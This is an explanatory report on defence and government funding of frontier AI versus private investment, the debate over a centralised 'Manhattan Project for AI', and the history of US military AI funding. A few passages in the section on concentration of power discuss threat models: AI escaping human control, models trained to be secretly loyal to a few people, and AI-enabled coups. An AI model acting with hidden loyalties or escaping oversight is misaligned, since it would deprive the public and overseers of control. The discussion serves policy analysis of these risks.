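# Government and Defence Funding of Advanced AI Research Compared with Private Investment

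## Who pays for advanced AI and how government money reaches it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of this work. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Computing is a very large part of their costs, because they train each new model on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. They pay these costs mainly through commercial financing, meaning money from private investors, lenders, public share sales and their own customers.

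Governments fund a small part of advanced AI research. Some of that money is defence funding, which comes from military or intelligence bodies. In the United States the largest such body is the Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Governments can still have substantial influence, because a military customer can ask for secrecy and a state laboratory can offer data that no investor has. Judging that influence requires knowing what the government is paying for, since "government funding" covers at least three different arrangements.

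### Paying for research, buying a product, hosting the work

A government pays for research when it funds work to discover something or to build something that does not exist yet. It buys a product when it pays to use a model that a company has already built with other people's money. It hosts AI work when it lets that work use government computers, land, laboratories or secure networks. Hosting may involve no payment.

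The best-known recent deal shows how easily these overlap. In July 2025 the DoD announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the aim was to speed up the department's adoption of AI under a "commercial-first" approach. The awards are mostly purchases, not grants to invent new models, but they include some paid development because the companies were to build "agentic workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. The same office was also placing commercial models inside the department's own data platforms, which is closer to hosting.

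When the DoD buys a licence from a company, it also supports the company's research a little, because the money goes into the same account that pays the researchers. Unlike a research funder, though, the buyer of a licence has no say in which research the money supports.

### The public routes

A research grant pays a university or institute to study a question that its researchers have usually proposed. The agency chooses among proposals, reads progress reports and can decline to renew the grant. It receives no product, and the researchers normally publish their results.

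A procurement contract obliges a supplier to deliver something the government has specified, at agreed prices, under long rules on competition, accounting and audit. The supplier may be delivering software or research, and an outsider cannot tell which from the form of the contract alone.

An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a US federal agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The two sides negotiate terms that those rules would largely dictate, including who owns the resulting data and inventions. A successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. Officials like OTAs because they attract companies that would not accept ordinary defence contracting.

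In a government laboratory, public employees do the work on publicly owned machines, sometimes alongside a company's staff. The company may receive no income, but instead get access to resources such as supercomputers or specialists who work with classified data.

Public investment funds lend to companies or buy shares in them. The DoD already lends through its Office of Strategic Capital. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20.0 billion to support the office's loans, and another $1.0 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund that could invest in AI hardware, among many other things. If the state buys shares in a company, it becomes a part-owner, and the terms of the shares determine whether it also gets a vote.

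Some public money reaches developers through a middleman. A military unit may use a model through a cloud provider or a defence software firm, and the contract then carries that firm's name. A search of government contracts for "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" will therefore miss part of what the government spends on their models.

### The private routes

In a venture round, investors buy new shares, at a negotiated price, in a company that is not on a stock exchange. They often also negotiate for access to company information and a board seat. The shares have no repayment date, and investors make money only if the company later pays dividends or somebody buys their shares for more than they paid.

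A company with a profitable older business can fund AI from its cash flow. Google and Meta, for example, earn most of their money from advertising and can spend it on AI without seeking new investors. A younger developer also spends revenue from its customers on research, but if that revenue doesn't cover its costs, it has to raise the rest from outside.

Debt comes from banks, bond buyers and specialised funds. The borrower must pay interest and repay the loan whether or not the next model succeeds, and lenders often take a claim on assets such as data centres. Lenders do not normally vote on company decisions, but a loan agreement can restrict what the company does until the loan is repaid.

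A public share sale lets anyone with a brokerage account buy part of a company. In exchange for access to that much larger pool of money, the company has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks.

### The sums side by side

| Money | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Four DoD awards of July 2025 | $0.8 billion | Combined ceiling over the life of the awards |
| DoD research on AI, fiscal 2027 | $2.2 billion | Request to Congress |
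| DoD AI and joint command systems, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Request, including the research above and a multi-year $46.0 billion for computing |
| DoD autonomous and remotely operated systems, fiscal 2027 | $54.0 billion | Request, partly multi-year |
| Anthropic's revenue | over $65 billion | Annual rate at the end of July 2026, from one unnamed source |
| OpenAI's revenue | near $70 billion | Annual rate in September 2026, from unnamed sources |
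| Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | about $725 billion | Plans for 2026, after first-quarter results |

These figures are of very different quality. The two revenue figures are annual rates, which scale recent sales up to a year, and not a year's accounts. The Anthropic figure comes from Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, and the OpenAI figure from Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. About six weeks earlier, in August, The Business Times (2026) had put OpenAI's rate at a little over $40 billion, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and a jump of that size in so short a time is a reason for caution.

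The capital spending total comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It is probably too low now, because Amazon later raised its planned spending, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026).

One ratio gives the scale. Four ceilings of $200 million make $800 million, and $800 million is about 0.1% of $725 billion.

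Both figures in that ratio are imperfect measures of AI research funding. The $200 million contract values are ceilings, not payments. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reports that the four companies compete for task orders, which are individual jobs under the award, and a company that wins few orders earns far less than $200 million. The $725 billion in capital spending covers land, buildings, chips and power equipment, much of which serves ordinary cloud customers, and excludes researchers' salaries. Even if only a tenth of it went to frontier AI, the four ceilings together would equal only about 1% of that tenth.

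Revenue is the better comparison for a single developer. A DoD award paid up to its full $200 million ceiling would equal about 0.3% of a year's sales at either OpenAI's or Anthropic's reported rate. Neither company would have to change its research plans without that money. If the DoD has strong influence over them, it must come from something other than the size of these awards.

### What the DoD has asked for and what Congress has passed

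The DoD's latest budget request is on another scale. It covers fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, officials put AI under one heading with the effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services in one network, and ask for $58.5 billion. The named lines are:

- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", which is computing infrastructure;
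- $6.8 billion to fit AI, whether bought or made in-house, into military and office systems;
- $2.3 billion for two networked command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network;
- $2.2 billion for research and development of AI techniques.

Research in the narrow sense is under 4% of the heading, and computing is nearly four-fifths. Officials say the government would own most of the computing capacity and contractors would own and run some of it. They also mention a "strategic training core". If Congress funds the computing, the DoD could host AI work on a larger scale than before. Even then, $46.0 billion spread over several years is about 6% of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

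Other reports give smaller figures for the same programme. FedScoop has reported a $29.5 billion spending plan for the AI Arsenal in fiscal 2027, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* identifies $4.2 billion in the procurement account. Adding either figure to the $46.0 billion would probably count the same money twice.

The autonomy money is even further from frontier AI. Its core is a programme called Drone Dominance, for which the request is $53.6 billion, counting defences against enemy drones. The largest single part, $16.9 billion, buys uncrewed vehicles and gives industry a reason to make more of them; another $13.5 billion goes to logistics. The part for software and control systems that let the machines work together is $4.5 billion. (The "over $74 billion" for drones in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget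 Request* (2026) is Drone Dominance plus $20.6 billion of other systems. It overlaps with the $54.0 billion in the table.)

The DoD may also plan to leave general research to private funders. One of its listed savings is $1.5 billion from cuts to science and technology, including research with no specific defence use that is "likely to receive commercial funding".

*Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the president's budget does not bind Congress and that this one depends on two separate acts of lawmaking. About $1.1 trillion is discretionary money, which Congress grants in yearly spending bills. The other $350 billion is "mandatory" money that the administration wants through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a bare majority. Congress first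 put DoD money into such a bill in 2025, when it gave the department about $150 billion. The new $350 billion includes all of the AI Arsenal money and $39.2 billion of the autonomy money, which together make up about three-quarters of the total requested under those two headings.

That bill is unlikely to pass. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* quotes Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican senator, as saying it was "safe to conclude" that no further reconciliation bill would come. The Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes reconciliation as a party-line route,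 and the new majority seems unlikely to use it for this purpose.

The ordinary spending bills are also late. None of the twelve for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law was holding spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for another to run until 31 March 2027. The AI infrastructure programme had no money in fiscal 2026, so extending that year's levels gives it nothing unless Congress writes in an exception.

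Appropriators have moved some of the requested money into the yearly bills. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the draft Senate defence bill includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time mandatory money, and adds $3 billion for the DoD's autonomous warfare group. The House committee gave that group $1 billion, while the administration had requested nearly $55 billion. Most of the gap reflects the administration's reliance on reconciliation more than any opposition to drones, but the group cannot spend the money unless Congress approves it.

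The public figures are also incomplete. The request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified, and the United States publishes little more than budget totals for its intelligence agencies. Defence funding for AI is therefore higher than the itemised lines add up to, but outsiders cannot work out by how much.

### Four questions to ask of any source of money

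Sums alone do not show what a paymaster gets in return. Four questions do more to tell one kind of funding from another.

1. **Who can direct or stop the work?** An agency can refuse to renew a grant, a shareholder may be able to vote out a board, and a supplier can turn a customer down. A government may hold several of these powers at once. Kalash, a policy researcher, argues in Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between the roles.
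2. **Who can see it?** Grant-holders usually publish. Private companies may keep nearly everything to themselves, and classification can shut out even most of a company's own staff. What matters here is external oversight: scrutiny by people outside both the developer and its paymaster, such as legislators, courts, auditors and the press.
3. **Who owns the results?** A customer who buys access to a model normally gets a licence and never holds the model itself. With paid research, ownership depends on the agreement, and a government that lends its computers does not own what a company trains on them unless the company has agreed to that.
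4. **Who bears the loss if it fails?** Shareholders can lose their whole investment, and lenders stand ahead of them in the queue for whatever is left. Taxpayers lose the grants they gave and the value of any shares they hold. They may also pay when they own nothing, because a government that has come to depend on one company's model has a reason to keep that company alive. Kalash wants governments to rule out automatic rescue in advance, and to require companies to keep critical public services running if the business fails.

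## Theoretical comparisons of one government project with competing companies

The four DoD awards of 2025 leave each company in charge of its own research. Some writers want the US government to replace the competing developers with a centralised project, a single government-led effort to build the country's most advanced AI. People often call this a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. No such project has been completed, so the debate relies on arguments, historical analogies and one simple mathematical model.

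Nearly everyone in this debate focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people, and on superintelligence, AI far beyond that level. Most assume such systems could arrive within years. If the systems are decades away, the case for a crash programme is much weaker.

### The case for a single project

The best-known advocate of a single government project is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also argues that a government project is the least bad option.

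Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the risk of espionage. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights from the full effort of the Chinese intelligence services. Protecting them would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government rooms and guards for the data centres. He considers security alone a sufficient reason for a government project.

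Others share his view of the danger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, though it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but states are far harder to keep out.

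Aschenbrenner also worries about racing, since a company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may lose to one that doesn't. He therefore wants a project that can use some of its lead to take precautions. He doubts that regulators could move fast enough to have the same effect, and expects the critical year to be more like fighting a war than setting product standards.

He also wants a lawful chain of command. He argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, an elected government should control it, because otherwise a company's chief executive could gain enough power to overthrow the state. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas he says the special governance arrangements at AI companies failed the first time anyone tested them.

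The project he expects might be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, with a relationship like the DoD's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Researchers would not necessarily become government employees. The companies would merge their frontier work more or less voluntarily, and Congress would supply much of the money. Companies would later be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it went from bombers to the 707 airliner.

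The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea in November 2024. MeriTalk reports that the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission emphasises getting there first. Aschenbrenner also wants a lead, but partly so that the project has time to slow down. Slowing down may be hard to justify in a programme that Congress funds to win a race.

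Of the arguments for a single government project, only the one about racing requires replacing many projects with one. If companies can't protect their weights, the government could guard several companies' data centres. If elected officials ought to control military uses of AI, they can do so by law without running the research.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out that argument mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

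The winner's safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

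Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is not worth it as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to

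*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

If two companies have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than the gap of 0.3 without risking its lead. Its score is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which the weaker company could match only by taking no precautions, making disaster certain. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would fall to 0.2, and the weaker company could win with safety just under 0.2. The weaker company would accept that chance of almost 20% because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader foresees this and stays at 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%, although neither company wants one.

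A lone team faces no such pressure. The paper's formulas are for two or more teams, but the result for one team follows directly from the payoffs in its model. Cutting safety can't improve a lone team's chance of winning, because it is certain to win. Its expected payoff is *s*, so it chooses full safety.

Disaster is also less likely when the companies are less hostile to each other. With the same two companies and *e* = 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At *e* = 0.3 or below, the leader can maintain full safety while its rival is still competing.

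Armstrong and colleagues then let chance set each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum that they call μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
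| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, reducing five bitter rivals to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%. Halving the enmity among all five has almost the same effect. In the other two rows, the merger reduces the risk more, but lower enmity still helps a good deal, so a merger isn't the only way to make the race safer.

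Ignorance of rivals' progress also lowers the risk, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. The paper warns, however, that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach agreements.

Adding teams can even reduce the risk. If μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

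The percentages can't be used as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure *c*, *e* or μ for a real company. The good result for a lone team also depends heavily on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. A real project might not know how to do that, however long it waited. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under a US national project, the same rating as for today's lightly regulated companies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development.

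The model may also overestimate how much competition erodes safety. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make a system that works. A company whose product ignores instructions will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix at least that fault.

### A foreign rival

A US government can merge American companies with each other but not with a Chinese project. Suppose companies with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 combine, and the merged project still has a capability of 0.7. If a foreign rival has a capability of 0.2, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival grows from 0.3 to 0.5. With *e* = 1, the leader can now maintain a safety level of 0.5, which is higher than before but half of what a lone team could maintain.

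If the foreign rival stands at 0.5, the merger alone does not widen the lead, because the foreign project was already the runner-up and the gap stays at 0.2. If spies copy the leader's work and bring the gap to zero, the leader cannot take any safety precautions without falling behind. Aschenbrenner's point about espionage therefore matters a great deal to his point about racing. Against a strong foreign rival, a merger helps only if it makes the combined project more capable than the leading company was alone.

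*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing power a combined project could assemble. Berg and Ho work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's spending peaked during the Apollo programme at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

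They assume that the project spends at the Apollo rate for three years, that four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, and that chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year. If the project trained one model for 100 days, at 40% of the chips' top speed, it would carry out about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations. They make a second estimate by extrapolating Nvidia's sales and supposing that the project collects most of the AI chips in the country. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and its training run would be about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations.

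Overall, Berg and Ho estimate that the project could train a model using 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could get this electricity by claiming power from gas plants already planned for 2027 under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones.

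Company spending has since made these sums look less extraordinary. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, about three times the Apollo-scale annual budget, although not all of it is for AI and the four companies don't pool their chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the spending boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. The DoD's whole multi-year request for its AI Arsenal is less than a fifth of the Apollo-scale budget for one year.

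A national project would thus add little money beyond what investors already provide, but it could combine computing that is now divided among companies. Berg and Ho calculate that combining existing computing, without faster growth in power supply, would give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have. They think consolidation alone would bring larger models forward by about a year. Even that might not happen, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a sudden rush of government orders would raise prices, and developers need time for trial runs before attempting a very large one.

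A year's gain widens the American lead only if China doesn't speed up as well. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests several ways the gain could disappear. China might centralise its own work in response, or blockade Taiwan. A single American project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. Politicians who had promoted the project to voters as a race against China might refuse to pause it even if the lead were large.

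Forethought also doubts that ending the race between domestic companies is worth as much as it seems. Regulators could restrain competing companies, although Forethought concedes that this might fail. Competition also gives companies reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Teams within a single project might compete with each other too. Forethought tentatively guesses that centralisation would intensify the race with China, but concedes that the opposite could happen if China lacks the chips to respond.

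On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from the intelligence agencies, but spies would try to break into it sooner and with more effort. Forethought therefore expects it to be better at stopping less capable thieves than at stopping China. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though it says it lacks security expertise. None of the precautions Aschenbrenner lists requires a single project, but protecting five companies would cost more than protecting one project, and the intelligence agencies have limited staff to spare.

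### Concentration of power

Forethought leans against a single government project, mainly because of the power the project would hold. When companies compete, several groups of experts can recognise misconduct at a rival and would be glad to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models widely. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and it would work so closely with the White House that the two might no longer be separate centres of power.

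In the extreme case, a few people could use the project to seize control of the state. According to Forethought, they could keep exclusive access to systems that nobody else can match, or they could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, which would be harder to detect if all the qualified experts worked in the same organisation. Tom Davidson and his co-authors discuss this danger at greater length in their work on AI-enabled coups. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but they would not need that cooperation if AI could do those jobs.

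Aschenbrenner's argument about command relies on officers refusing illegal orders. This is a serious problem because an officer's refusal matters much less if machines can carry out the order. He replies that private control is worse. The armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, he says, and nobody proposes to restrain them by giving nuclear weapons to many companies. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave superintelligence to a chief executive, but a weaker one to people who want government and companies to check each other.

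Good design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests that the project might be limited to training and testing models, with private companies adapting them and selling access. Congress could also bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But without competition to force it to sell widely, a monopoly would do so only while the rule stood, and a very powerful project might ignore the rule. If the project's technology improved fast enough, its influence might extend well beyond one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it.

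Much of the disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. Forethought's note on a single project puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and accepts that a higher figure could change its conclusion. The more someone worries about loss of control relative to dictatorship, the more political risk they will accept for a project that can slow down. Barnett and Scher worry about both, and their ratings don't favour a national project. They rate it better than today's arrangement on misuse by criminals or terrorists, worse on war and on lasting authoritarian rule, and no better on loss of control.

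### Sabotage by rivals

An American government project could lead to war because other countries may not wait for it to finish. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher explain that under this kind of deterrence, states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that might upset the balance of power, and AI development slows because everyone takes the threat seriously. A national project that openly aimed to win would be an obvious target for sabotage.

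The arrangement works only if each state can see what the others are doing and could damage it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let rival governments look in. Aschenbrenner wants close to the opposite. If his project sealed itself off, an anxious rival might attack before it was too late. Companies' data centres could also be targets, so deterrence doesn't clearly favour private development, but it does make secrecy more dangerous than a comparison of theft risks alone would suggest.

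### Company and state as checks on each other

Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, has since proposed keeping development in the private sector. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one or more AI companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, presumably the American one, could block a dangerous product, stop work on new models until they met safety standards, or require staff vetting. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders.

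Bostrom calls the result a kind of dual veto. The company decides what to build and whom to sell it to, and the government decides what the law allows, so a dangerous use of AI would normally need the consent of both. He suggests keeping some data centres abroad to make seizure less attractive. He also suggests giving several countries digital keys, so that enough of them acting together could shut the computers down if the American government broke its promises.

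In the race model's terms, shared ownership is a way to reduce enmity. A foreign investor would make money from an American success and so would fear it less. If that lowered *e* from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.3 could double its level of safety. Bostrom accepts that shareholdings wouldn't make China give up its own AI work today, but he thinks they might make that work less urgent.

He also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than American nationalisation, which would give no stake to the 95.8% of humanity living elsewhere. He estimates a Gini index (where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything) of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for an American national project. The 0.96 figure assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over the project, which he considers generous. Even so, the gap is small, and under his scheme the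 rich would have far more votes than the poor.

A harder problem is whether the company's veto and the government's would stay independent. Bostrom expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary regulation, and suggests that officials might need to work inside the company. The more closely officials and the company work together, the less likely either is to refuse the other. Bostrom also acknowledges that AI companies could be easier to seize than defence contractors, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people. Neither veto protects the public when the company and the president want the same thing.

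### Designs between the extremes

Some proposals accept a government project and try to make it safer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US should have one. She recommends seven features, drawing on interviews with experts:

1. **Fast reporting of danger.** Technical staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff can also register dissent through a representative who keeps them anonymous.
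2. **Rules for pausing.** Both technical staff and leaders can stop work in an emergency, and the project must make a case for safety before each new stage.
3. **A board with legal authority.** Congress empowers technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Separate teams check how managers handle risk and estimate the chance of catastrophe.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights, threats of attack or a power grab inside the project.
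6. **Research on verification.** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have when they help to build their successors.

For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. But a quick warning helps only if the president is willing to act on it, and most of the seven features operate inside the project. The main exception is the board, because its power would come from Congress. Even with that authority, it would need courts or legislators to enforce its decisions against a determined president.

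Belfield proposes a partnership in which the US, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in heavily guarded American data centres. He ranks this against a purely national project and private development on seven qualities. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first only for security, and private development only for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he considers the debate unsettled.

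Allies would have some influence because the US needs them. The machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. A surprise attack would also be harder to carry out if several governments and companies had to know about the plan. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies consulted and free to leave. Their power would depend on whether they were willing to withdraw chips and money from a country that many of them rely on for defence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and includes a draft treaty for a jointly run project.

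Soft nationalisation is a gradual growth of state control over AI companies without state ownership. It requires no founding treaty or merger. Officials might start with security rules and staff vetting, then restrict customers, then ask to approve new models. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to years of lawsuits. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much computing to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

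Defence companies already operate under much of this government control. Bostrom lists security clearances, government inspectors inside factories, priority orders and limits on foreign shareholders. The government also influences these companies by being their main customer. It is far from being the main customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would have to rely more on legal powers, or buy shares, to influence them.

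Soft nationalisation could give the government better security and more say over military use while several companies keep competing. It would not end the race between them unless officials also controlled when each company could train its next model. It could also be harder to hold to account than an openly declared project. Congress would have to vote on a trillion-dollar merger, but officials can gradually add contract conditions and security rules without anyone voting on their combined effect.

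## Historical record of US military funding for AI research, 1946 to 2022

The arguments for and against a single government AI project depend on guesses about how a state would treat the researchers it funded. The US military has funded AI researchers since the 1950s and provided most of the country's AI research funding from the 1960s to the 1990s. Its officials asked for almost nothing in return at first, but later wanted working machines by agreed dates.

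### Private beginnings and the first military money

AI as a named field began with private money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence. Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM joined the application. The foundation gave $7,500, and the companies paid their own staff. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of federal support for computing, researchers at Bell and IBM gave the field credibility it might otherwise have lacked. IBM then lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

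The military was already funding some of the same people. The Navy had created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 to keep scientists working on military problems after the war. In computing, ONR paid for mathematics, conferences, publications and new machines. During the 1950s, ONR and the Air Force also funded most of the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for nearly all the work on their Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a famous work of mathematical logic and is widely regarded as the first successful AI program.

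The arrangement at MIT was even more casual. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky made a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded laboratory there. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine. In return they helped supervise six graduate students his laboratory was supporting.

### Licklider's office, 1962 to 1969

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 to protect the Department of Defense from technological surprises. Congress added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA. In 1962 the agency opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to think together. The National Research Council reports that the office was spending $15 million by 1965, far more than the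 Office of Naval Research and other agencies spent on computing.

The largest early award went to MIT for Project MAC, which developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one big computer at once. The project received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. When its annual budget was $2.3 million, about a third, or roughly $770,000 a year, went to AI. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and started an AI laboratory, which IPTO made a third main centre alongside MIT and Carnegie. In 1965 Stanford received enough extra money to buy better computers and begin five team projects.

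IPTO had a handful of staff. A programme manager with an idea needed to convince two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA, and researchers could have an answer within weeks. Unlike at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main civilian funder of basic research, no outside panel of scientists reviewed the proposals. At least three of the university centres had generous contracts that ran for three years at a time, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's work on machine intelligence.

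Newell remembered ARPA's terms fondly. Once the agency had paid, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". His group gave ARPA only a general account of its plans. Newell was a grateful recipient and may have exaggerated his freedom, but the National Research Council also describes the supervision as light. It says this was because ARPA hired managers who had done research in the field themselves and did not need to watch every step.

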